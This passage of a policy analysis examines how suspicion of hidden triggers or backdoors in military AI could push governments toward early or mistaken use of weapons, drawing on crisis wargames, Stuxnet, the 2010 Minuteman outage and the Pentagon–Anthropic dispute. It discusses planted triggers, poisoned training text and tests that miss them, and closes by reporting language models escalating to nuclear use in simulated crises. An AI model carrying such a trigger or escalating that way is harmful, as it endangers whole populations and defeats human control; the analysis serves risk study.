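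The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect. If a quarter of cabinets in this position would use nuclear weapons, it is almost impossible that none of the teams would have done so. But the result is compatible with a rate of one in ten, which no government would find reassuring in a serious crisis. Ruling out a rate above 3% would take 99 such teams without a single nuclear attack, which is more than all the teams that played the invasion scenario.

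Even that calculation applies only to teams like these in a game like this one, and it doesn't account for the differences between three hours in a classroom and a real war. Players do seem to have paid attention. In the online version, 97.5% answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who took an identical survey.

### From a hacked command system to suspect AI forces

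The largest difference from the AI case is that the players were deciding about nuclear weapons. Their reluctance to use them outweighed most other considerations, and no comparable reluctance guards against the early use of drones or conventional missiles. In the invasion scenario, 85% of teams ordered air attacks and 78% attacked at sea, although only 37% invaded territory in return. If the weakness card had concerned an AI that ran the air force, the cabinet would have been choosing whether to use it now or later in a war that had already started. The result of none out of 23 is very weak evidence about that choice.

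The game also gave each team a single move and no opponent. Schneider and colleagues point out, as a partial answer, that many teams wrote conditional plans ("if they do this, we do that"). But players never had to decide what to do as the weakness took effect. In a war fought with AI, one squadron might go silent while the others kept flying, and leaders might take that as a sign that they had only hours left.

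Both countries had full arsenals, which made it easier to wait. As Cimbala argued, a state with a few dozen missiles has more to fear from a hidden fault. When the researchers asked what would change if Other State were stronger or weaker, most players in the uprising scenario thought a conventional attack would become more attractive, though fewer thought so after the invasion. Nationality may also matter. Americans made up 71% of the players, and the session with Indian and Pakistani experts, whose countries have fought over a disputed border region, stopped after the uprising. Schneider and colleagues call for comparing players across cultures and levels of expertise.

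In other respects the game fits AI forces better than the systems it was about. The researchers conceded that an attack like the one on the card would probably work only against a highly centralised command system with very few backups. An army that runs the same model in most of its units is close to having such a system. Schneider (2026) has since argued that the danger of a cyberattack depends largely on the shape of the network it targets. In this account, heavily centralised command hubs encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity and entanglement make accidental or inadvertent use more likely. A single model shared by many units, with tangled connections to sensors and weapons, could create both risks.

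The card also gave players more information than a real scan of a model is likely to provide. Players learned that the enemy had a way in, whereas a suspicious state may have only a few odd phrases recovered from a model's memory. Milder suspicion should have a milder effect, whichever way it pushes. Yet many teams were more relaxed than the card justified. They planned to patch the weakness or demonstrate that their system was resilient, although they had no known way to fix it. Believing in a quick repair may have made it easier to wait. Engineers who cannot find a trigger in a neural network could not honestly assure leaders that a quick repair was possible.

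The game also did not distinguish a weakness that a team could avoid by launching early from one that it could not. Two versions of the card would have done this, one in which the weapons would fail after a set date and one in which the launch order itself would cause the failure. If the use-or-lose argument is right, only the version with a date should produce early use. No published game appears to have made this comparison.

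### Games about military AI

Since 2023 several groups have run crisis games about AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two from early that year, with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which has to protect an ally against Purple State, a nuclear rival. The organisers gave one group an intelligence estimate of how far Purple State relied on AI. The other group knew that Purple State had AI, but not how Purple State used it. Over three rounds, Purple State's scripted moves escalated from political pressure to limited missile strikes and then to mass conventional attacks on Green State's satellites, early-warning radars, airfields and ports.

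In the rounds with military strikes, players who knew about the rival's AI and players who did not gave estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation that were not significantly different. In the last round, those who knew retaliated with limited strikes that left a way out. Those who did not know struck harder, though still with conventional weapons, because they thought a sharp escalation would end the crisis sooner. CSIS treats this as a possible new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests a rival's capabilities to reduce its own uncertainty.

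In the CSIS games, players doubted the enemy's AI and had no reason to doubt their own. The result still matters to a state that suspects its own AI is compromised, because a rival unsure how much of that AI still works, or how it will behave, may hit harder. The games had only 29 players, so finding no difference in nuclear risk proves little, and CSIS acknowledges that there were too few participants and too few non-Americans.

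In the discussions, some players feared that an attack on Purple State's communications would make its algorithms worse, because they would keep giving advice based on old information. A state would run the same risk if it cut its own model off from outside messages to keep out a signal that could activate a hidden trigger.

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, held in Washington with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Policy specialists and academics considered a fast, lethal attack by large numbers of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses. They put diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, first, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They saw economic sanctions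 as a slower tool. The lowest-ranked response was a nuclear weapon whose electromagnetic pulse would knock out the drones' electronics. Participants judged it the least probable and most escalatory option, and agreed that its use over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

Kunertova concludes that using AI in an attack does not by itself lower the threshold for nuclear use, because that threshold depends on the targets, the damage and the deaths. This is a plausible expert opinion rather than an experimental result, because no comparison group faced the same attack without AI. It also concerns AI used by the enemy. Participants were not asked what they would do if they thought an enemy had tampered with NATO's own models.

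Kunertova notes that leaders short of time may rely more heavily on outputs that an enemy has corrupted. If so, a compromised state might act rashly because it trusted its AI too much. She also argues that an attack on AI that a unit needs in order to operate may justify a stronger response than a retaliatory cyberattack, and she recommends that NATO give commanders authority in advance for when time is short. Some teams in the 2023 game also gave commanders authority in advance, but they did so to get around a broken command system.

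Other recent games are further from the question. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which players formed a mock committee of senior American officials and recommended a government response to a crisis involving advanced AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* mentions a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on the use of AI in nuclear command, and calls for more games designed as experiments. League and Dawson (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026) put AI models, not people, in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute.

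None of these results cover forces that have been turned against their own side. In the 2023 game, the enemy could stop Our State's weapons from launching but could not aim or fire them, so no cabinet had reason to switch its own weapons off. The American military did roughly that in the 2003 Iraq war, when commanders effectively took the Patriot system offline after its second friendly-fire shootdown, according to CNAS (2026). The United States was winning that war comfortably, whereas a state that relied on AI interceptors against an equal opponent would lose far more by doing the same.

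## How governments have reacted to suspected sabotage of their weapons

Real governments have sometimes faced the same suspicion as the players in the game. In four cases, the public record shows roughly what officials suspected and how they responded. None of the four governments used its weapons early, though not all of them could have.

### Iran after Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. News reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. The worm spread to many thousands of computers and left most of them unharmed, much like a dormant trigger. When it found the specific arrangement of industrial controllers at Natanz, it drove the centrifuges too fast, later slowed them almost to a stop, and fed the control room recordings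 of normal readings.

Iran's engineers did not know why their centrifuges were failing. They blamed bad parts and incompetence as well as possible sabotage, David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012, citing American, European and Israeli officials. When a few machines failed, the engineers shut down whole groups of 164 to search every machine, and managers dismissed staff. The engineers came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to report by radio what they saw. Around the start of 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges. Sanger's sources were on the attacking side and had an interest in making the operation look clever, but international inspectors also recorded the removals.

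A security company in Belarus identified the worm in June 2010. That November President Ahmadinejad admitted that enemy software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, and said Iranian experts had dealt with it. Iran replaced the broken machines, and Natanz was soon enriching uranium faster than before. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks on the websites of American banks and for a virus that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012. Many analysts assume these attacks were retaliation, but they came a year or more later and stayed within computer networks.

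The Iranian case is weak evidence about early use, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and centrifuges are not weapons. It does show that suspicion can add to the damage from sabotage, since the engineers shut down 164 machines to find the fault in a few. An army that grounded every drone running a suspect model would add to its own losses in the same way. A rival could therefore get much of the effect of planting a trigger in the model by convincing the army that it contained one.

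### North Korea's failed missiles

In 2016 North Korea failed in seven of its eight tests of the Musudan, a missile meant to reach the American base on Guam. In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that three years earlier President Obama had ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. They could not establish how many of the failures, if any, these attacks had caused. Some experts blamed poor manufacturing, and North Korea had repeated tests within weeks of a failure, which left its engineers little time to find the fault.

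It is not known how sure the North Korean government was that its missile launches were being sabotaged. Sanger and Broad wrote that Kim Jong Un had reportedly ordered an inquiry in late 2016 into whether the Americans were responsible. North Korea stopped testing the Musudan and turned to missiles with a different engine. Three launches failed in April 2017, but in May the new Hwasong-12 flew successfully, and by the end of November North Korea had tested three intercontinental missiles. The change of engine would have made sense for purely technical reasons, so it does not prove that Kim believed the launches were being sabotaged.

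Of the four cases, this one came closest to a crisis. In August 2017 President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and North Korea announced a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam. North Korea had just seen most of its missiles fail and had some reason to doubt them, but it neither attacked nor backed down. It also had a large artillery force within range of Seoul, which an enemy could not disable by tampering with missile parts. This fallback made it safer to wait. North Korea has since worried about its command system as well as its missiles, and a 2022 law provides for automatic nuclear strikes if an enemy attack endangers that system.

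### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010 a launch control centre at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to the Pentagon news service article *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). These were one-ninth of America's land-based intercontinental missiles. *Out of Control* (2010), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, quotes a report that crews in their bunkers could no longer communicate with the missiles and that the failure also affected built-in security protections.

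The Air Force immediately sent troops to inspect the missile sites. Pessin (2010) reported in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* that they found no damage and no evidence of sabotage, and that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board at a control centre. The same type of part had failed at two other centres in the late 1990s. Teams from two bases then tried to reproduce the fault. Even after they thought they had isolated the part, an Air Force spokesman told the Taipei Times (2010) that the cause might be the part itself, its installation or the way the system had queried it. The military opened two investigations.

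Officials were fairly sure within days that nobody had attacked the system, and they were in no hurry. The White House was briefed on the Tuesday, three days after the failure, according to Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. No attack was expected, and the submarines and eight-ninths of the land-based missiles were still in contact.

Accounts differ on how much had failed. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in the New York Times in 2017 that the crews could not have fired them on the president's orders, or told whether someone else was trying to. Both may be right, because Minuteman missiles can also receive launch orders from an aircraft. Blair added that Obama, not satisfied with the explanation, had ordered a wider search for weaknesses. Officials cited by Blair said the search found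 that hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. The first inquiry had correctly ruled out sabotage but had not found this weakness.

Engineers could take out the suspect circuit board and test it. A neural network has no such part to remove, but if the unit recorded all the model's inputs, engineers can run an identical copy on them and see whether it misbehaves again.

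Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, found no publicly disclosed cyberattack on any nuclear weapons system by then. They warned that an outage like the one in Wyoming could bring leaders to the brink of a nuclear attack if it happened during a crisis. Like Levite and colleagues, they thought that finding malicious code during a conflict could raise the risk of nuclear use. This is the judgement of experienced people, but the 2010 Wyoming outage neither supports nor contradicts it because there was no crisis at the time.

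### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Only one of the four cases involved AI, and it began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In late 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

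The law that Hegseth invoked defines such a risk partly as the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a national security system, which comes close to describing a planted trigger. Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the reasoning in a four-page memorandum. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the department would be running a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government said the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour if it felt that the military was crossing its "red lines".

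These fears resemble those of a state that suspects a rival of sabotage, except that they concern a supplier. The department responded by replacing the supplier's products, which was a slow process. In early March its chief information officer gave it 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that systems supporting nuclear weapons and missile defence were to come first, and that some uses might continue past the deadline. The deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026), which obtained a second memorandum. The second memorandum was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

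Meanwhile the military kept using the model in the US war with Iran. Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude helped with intelligence assessments and target identification there even after the Pentagon had ousted it. Officials may have feared sabotage but thought that losing the model in wartime would be worse, or they may not have feared sabotage much.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court took the second view in August. She found no evidence in the record of any technical means by which Anthropic could disable or change a model in use. Neither side disputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, or see what users ask it. The government had stopped arguing otherwise, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal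 designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, writing "we are very close here". She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

An appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a separate case under a different law. It held by two votes to one that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform national security tasks (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law applies to what the company does, regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals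 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the request was still pending on 20 November.

The two courts partly considered different stages. Lin's findings concern a model already in use, which does not change until the department installs a new one. The majority in Washington was concerned with how the company designs the model before delivery. A supplier planting a trigger would also do so before delivery and would need no access afterwards, so Anthropic's lack of an off switch does not by itself rule out a trigger. Nothing in either case suggests that Anthropic planted anything.

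Lin also observed that the government never explained why its own testing would miss hidden biases. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, so a model with a hidden trigger would pass if none of the prompts contained that trigger. The department could have argued this, but the argument would apply to every supplier's model, including those that replaced Claude.

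### Investigate, replace, test

Iran, North Korea and the Air Force all seem to have looked for the cause, changed the parts and tried again. The Pentagon instead announced Claude's replacement first, three days before Michael's memorandum. It could do this because other companies were ready to supply models, and it did not have to prove that Claude was unsafe. If a state cannot find a trigger by testing, replacing the model without waiting for proof may be sensible, provided that the new model comes from a different source and the state has time.

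These governments had much more time than they would in a crisis. The Wyoming fault lasted 45 minutes, and the search for its cause took days. The Pentagon allowed itself half a year, and Iran spent months working on its centrifuges before anyone identified the worm. None of these governments expected an attack within hours that would exploit the weakness. The United States was fighting Iran in 2026, but Iran could not destroy the American arsenal and was not allied with Anthropic. Each government risked little by waiting, so their patience is weak evidence of how a government would act if it thought it could lose everything by waiting.

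There are also only four cases. Even if they closely resembled a crisis, all four governments holding back would be compatible with a rate of early use as high as 53%, by the same calculation used for the 23 game teams.

Secrecy also skews the record. The public knows about Stuxnet because the worm escaped from Natanz, and about the Wyoming outage because officials talked to reporters. A government that found a trigger and removed it would have good reason to keep quiet, so calm responses are probably more common than the record suggests. The record could also miss that suspected sabotage caused a war, since leaders rarely announce that they attacked because they had stopped trusting their own weapons. Suspicion can push the saboteur to act too. In 2024, Israel detonated explosives hidden in the pagers of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, reportedly because it feared they would be discovered.

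### How rare pre-emptive war has been

No government is known to have gone to war over doubts about its weapons, so the nearest historical rate is for wars that began from fear of attack in general. In a 1995 article in *International Security*, Reiter classed a war as pre-emptive if the attacker struck mainly because it believed the other side was about to attack. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found three, or about 4%: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

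Reiter's explanation is that leaders take the political damage from striking first seriously even when they see a military advantage. In October 1973, for example, Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir knew hours beforehand that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but she rejected a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she did not want to lose American support. However, her government trusted its air force to work the next day, and a government that suspects a hidden trigger in its weapons may not have that confidence.

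A later and broader count gives a much higher figure. It classes between 19% and 33% of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars as pre-emptive or preventive, with 29% as the best estimate. For wars after 1945, the range is 30% to 39%. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, even if no attack is near. The two counts are compatible because the gap comes mostly from including preventive wars and from disputes over how to classify particular wars. Historians still argue, for example, about whether Germany in 1914 feared an imminent attack or Russia's growing strength.

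A state that believes its AI forces will fail on some future date has a preventive motive, because it fears its own decline. If it also expects to be attacked soon, it has a preemptive motive too. So Reiter's 4% is probably too low a starting point, and the 29% includes many wars over long shifts in power, which have little in common with a suspected trigger.

Both figures give the share of wars that began in a certain way, not the chance that a frightened government strikes. They leave out the crises in which leaders feared an attack and no war followed. If there were 30 such crises in Reiter's period besides the three that ended in pre-emptive war, about one frightened government in eleven struck first. If there were 300, it was about one in a hundred. The rate for nuclear forces may be lower, because all three of Reiter's pre-emptive wars began with conventional armies and air forces.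 For the same reason, those wars are a closer guide to what a government might do with drones and missiles that it no longer trusts.

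## Launching on warning

A government that would never strike first may still fire before an enemy's missiles land. The leader who orders a launch on warning has only sensor reports to go on, and if they are wrong, the order starts the war. A leader who suspects a dormant trigger may doubt the weapons, which is a reason to fire them before the first warhead arrives, or doubt the warning, which is a reason to hold fire.

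### From the first sensor report to the order

American procedure is the best documented. If Russia fires missiles from its own territory, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors within a minute or two, and duty officers in Colorado have about three minutes to judge whether the signal could be real. If they think so, they set up a conference call that soon includes the president. Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later and give a better idea of their number and targets. The missiles take about half an hour to arrive, and American missile crews need several minutes to receive, authenticate and carry out an order to fire. That leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide, and less if the missiles come from a submarine near the coast. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

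Officers trust a warning more when the satellites and the radars agree. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Checks of this kind have worked before. In November 1979 a training scenario of a full Soviet attack ran by mistake on the live warning computers in Colorado, and fighters took off. The officers contacted the sensor sites directly and learned that none had detected a launch. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

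AI could be used at any of these steps, to filter the satellite images, match them with radar tracks, estimate the targets or draft the summary that the president hears. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American arms control officials, lists early warning among the areas where AI is starting to appear. If a single model combines the satellite and radar data, their agreement means much less, because one fault in the model can make them appear to agree. The officers of 1979 could bypass their computers because people at the sensor sites were still reading the raw signals, a check that is lost when a military no longer has such people.

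Doubt about the forces arises a few minutes later, when the president asks what weapons are available. The answer comes from a status report, and if the suspect AI also compiles that report, a full list of working missiles is weak evidence that the missiles work.

### Which doubt counts for more

A rival has little reason to plant a false warning, because the missiles it provoked would land on the rival. The rival would gain more from a trigger that hid a real attack, or from one that raised so many false alarms that officers stopped believing true ones. A third country that wanted the other two to fight would have more reason to fake an attack. A leader who sees a warning should therefore worry more about an accidental error in the AI than about a planted one. A leader who fears a trigger that hides attacks also has reason to be nervous when there is no warning.

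The case for firing at once also has a weakness. A rival that holds a trigger and has decided to attack would probably send the signal before or during its missile launch. By the time a satellite detected the launch, the trigger would have fired, and launching within ten minutes would be too late to avoid its effects. The rival might wait, because forces that suddenly went dead would themselves be a warning. Firing at once helps only if the trigger takes effect between detection and impact, or if the incoming warheads would destroy whatever the trigger had spared.

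The earlier calculation can be adapted to this choice. The figures are again invented.

Firing on warning: p × (A + s × V) + (1 − p) × W

Waiting for impact: p × (A + r × V)

Here p is the chance that the warning is true, and A and V are the same losses as before. The chance that retaliation fails is r if the leader waits and s if the leader fires at once. Firing on a false alarm brings a loss of W = 80, the same as starting a war. This calculation assumes that early retaliation doesn't reduce the damage from missiles already in flight. Firing is then better when p is above W / (W + (r − s) × V).

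| What the leader believes about the forces | Fires if p is above (V = 20) | Fires if p is above (V = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and most would survive (r = 0.1, s = 0) | 98% | 89% |
| A trigger would stop them after impact but probably not before (r = 0.8, s = 0.1) | 85% | 53% |
| A trigger would stop them either way (r = s = 0.8) | never | never |

Doubt about the forces can therefore greatly lower the probability of attack at which a leader would fire, but only if firing early gets ahead of the compromise's trigger. How far a warning exceeds that threshold depends on the sensors. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack in any given hour of the crisis, that the sensors would always detect a real attack, and that ordinary faults produce a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand. A warning is then about 91% likely to be true. A leader who trusts this figure but suspects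 the second kind of compromise fires in both columns.

The leader may also doubt the AI that reads the sensors. If that doubt adds a 1% chance of a false alarm in that hour, the warning is only 48% likely to be true, and the same leader waits in both columns. In this example, doubt about the warning outweighs doubt about the forces, though narrowly where V is 100. If the added chance is 0.5%, the warning is 63% likely to be true and the leader with V = 100 fires.

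This restraint weakens as the crisis gets worse. If the chance of an attack in that hour is 10%, a warning from the doubtful system is still 91% likely to be true, and the leader fires in both columns. Distrust of the sensors therefore gives the least protection against false alarms when an attack already seems likely.

A mistaken launch is usually less harmful with conventional forces. If W is 20 and V is 20, the bar in the second row falls from 85% to 59%. The leader can also reverse some conventional launches, since an operator can call drones back if the warning turns out to be false. But this works only if the recall order reaches a model that still obeys it.

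### A false report that looked like any other

A leader can discount a doubtful AI-generated warning only if someone mentions that AI produced it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026, CNN) describes a case from spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. The US military was alarmed by an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and nobody mentioned until very late that AI had produced the report.

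Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about information on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

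The evidence is thinner than the headlines suggest. It rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not answer CNN's questions. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources described the move to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board. One source said the report had "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* described the incident as a near miss with World War III, which goes well beyond what any quoted source claimed. A boarding could have led to a fight between American and Chinese forces, but nobody has reported that either side considered nuclear weapons.

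No one suggested sabotage, but the incident matters here because a planted trigger in the same chatbot could have produced the same report, and readers would have had no more reason to doubt it. The second use of AI did much of the harm because it put an unchecked guess into the format that commanders are used to believing. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that one source told CNN such errors were not isolated in the intelligence agencies, and that several said younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. Officials also told CNN that the government had no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

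The check that saved the operation came "shortly before" it was due, by which point the military had had time to launch aircraft and prepare a boarding. A missile warning doesn't allow that much time. Officers reading one would need to know already which parts came from AI and have another way to test them.

### Taking something else for an attack

The central argument of Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, is that a leader's fear of cyberattack can be dangerous even if it is inaccurate, because escalation depends on whether the potential victim thinks an attack might work. He allows that cyberattacks on nuclear command systems may turn out to be weak. He considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful and expects at best a "pause button" that delays a launch until the victim finds another way to send the order. But he cites a study of Chinese analysts who were acutely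 aware that hackers might get into China's nuclear command system. Among Russian specialists, three thought their country's systems were isolated enough to be safe, while another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat to nuclear forces.

A cyberattack can also be invisible until someone tries to launch, so a state that believes its opponent is skilled enough may conclude that it is under attack even when it sees no sign of an attack. A false missile warning is disproved within half an hour, when nothing lands, but no such event disproves a false belief in a hidden intrusion or a hidden trigger, and a clean scan does not rule out a trigger. Acton adds that in a crisis, operators may blame an enemy for a breakdown to avoid being blamed themselves. The people who run a military AI model would face the same temptation whenever it made an embarrassing mistake.

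He then sets out three ways in which cyber operations could lead a state to conclude wrongly that somebody was attacking its deterrent.

A state may mistake spying for an attack, a danger Levite and colleagues also describe. With AI, an intruder might copy a model's weights to predict how the state's forces will react. Engineers could quickly check for tampering by comparing the stored weights with a fingerprint taken at delivery. If the two match, the intruder has not changed that file. But a match would not rule out a trigger that was already in the model at delivery, and a rival with a stolen copy can search it at leisure for inputs that make it fail. The state would therefore still have reason for fear even if it could prove that the intruder had only spied.

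The victim's own response can mislead the rival. Suppose a government starts a routine hunt for triggers during a tense week. It takes some air-defence units off line, moves others to backup systems, replaces software at command posts and runs tests that involve real launchers. A rival watching by satellite could mistake this for preparation to fight. Acton expects a frightened state to disperse its mobile missiles or issue threats, and he thinks these steps make later nuclear use more likely. A trigger hunt could have the same effect even if nobody intended a threat.

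A cyber operation may also spread further than its planner intended. Acton's example is malware that a state puts into a conventional network and that spreads into systems for nuclear operations. Many states make this easier by using the same equipment for both. Every nuclear power except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and the United States has warning and communication systems that serve both kinds of operation. With AI, the victim may spread the compromise itself. A rival might plant a trigger in an open model, hoping that it will end up in a logistics tool, and the victim's engineers might adapt that model for several other purposes, including missile warning. Engineers who found the trigger there could not know that the rival was targeting logistics.

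Finally, the victim may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered intrusions into military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. A state in a crisis may feel that it has to assume the worst of its opponent. Attribution may be harder still for a trigger in a neural network. A recovered phrase shows what sets off the behaviour but not who wrote it. Someone may have put poisoned text on the internet years before the developer collected it for training, and some triggers may have no author, because a model can learn an unwanted association by accident.

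Some of these mistakes can happen without a fear of being disarmed. In Acton's judgement, the United States was confident in 2020 that its forces would survive an attack. But if it wrongly concluded during a war with Russia that Russia was hacking its early-warning system, it might think Russia was trying to weaken its missile defences, which rely on warning data, before a nuclear attack. Acton calls this a "misinterpreted warning". A state that found a trigger in an AI that reads its radar data could reason the same way, even if its rival had planted the trigger years before and intended it only for use against conventional air defence.

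His 2018 article on the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems describes another danger, the "damage-limitation window". Some states plan to reduce the harm of a nuclear war by destroying enemy launchers before they fire and shooting down any missiles that are still launched, which requires good sensors and communications. If a conventional war is wearing these down, the state may feel that it will soon lose the chance to limit the damage, and may escalate while it still can. This pressure falls on strong states, since weak ones have no such option to lose. A strong state would have an obvious reason to fear losing an AI that tracks mobile missile launchers. However, leaders who suspect the AI has been compromised must also doubt its list of launchers, so an attack based on that list could waste their best weapons on empty roads.

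Acton reasons about what states might conclude. Only one of his cyber examples, from 1998, is a documented misjudgement, and it did not lead to escalation against Iraq over the hack. The crisis game of 2018 to 2020 gave his argument little support, but its players had a firm intelligence finding and no warning of incoming missiles. Nobody has tested a suspected weakness together with a doubtful missile warning, where Acton's argument is strongest.

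### What governments have declared

A mistaken belief is more dangerous if the government has already tied it to nuclear use. The American posture review of 2018 did this openly by holding out the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. Acton has this policy in mind when he describes a misinterpreted warning. The 2022 review no longer spells this out, but it keeps the general idea that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, and it sets a high bar for nuclear use. It also states that the United States can launch while an attack is under way but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can absorb a first strike. That claim is credible for a country whose submarines are safe (the first row of the table above).

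Russia's policy is more explicit. The principles President Putin approved in June 2020 list the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. Another is enemy action against critical state or military sites, if disabling them would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The official English translation uses "attack", but the Russian word, *vozdeystvie*, is broader and can mean any action upon something. The text does not require an explosion, so a trigger in the command system could qualify.

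The November 2024 version keeps both conditions and adds a third, reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. The warnings that could lead to nuclear use now include swarms of small, slow objects, which are harder to identify than ballistic missiles and which a state might well use AI to sort. Much then depends on what counts as "reliable", which the document does not define. The conditions permit Russia to use nuclear weapons but do not oblige it to, and a government benefits from making them sound broad. Still, under the published text, a Russian officer's discovery of a trigger could be grounds for nuclear use.

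China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, in any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to tampering, however severe, but not launch on warning. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, argues that China could fire after confirming an enemy nuclear launch and before the warheads arrive, and still keep its promise. China has since built early-warning satellites and large fields of missile silos, and the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards an "early warning counterstrike". Silos are easier to find than mobile launchers, so their value depends partly on launching the missiles before the silos are hit. As China relies more on warning, false warnings and doubts about the software that produces them do more harm.

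No nuclear state appears to have said how it would treat a trigger hidden in an AI model. The nearest category in the American and Russian texts is an attack on nuclear command, and it is debatable whether a dormant trigger counts as an attack before anyone activates it. A rival could plant one believing it was only preparing an option, while the victim saw grounds for nuclear use.

### Deadlines in simulated crises

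Short deadlines make launch on warning very risky, and one recent study shows how much they can change an AI's advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a stated deadline. Each turn, both players chose a move at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. Payne scored the options from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores.

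GPT-5.2 changed most. Its median peak score per game was 175 without a deadline, about the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, between a threat of strategic strikes and a final warning. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline, so escalating late helped it win. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to about 850 under both conditions. It won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

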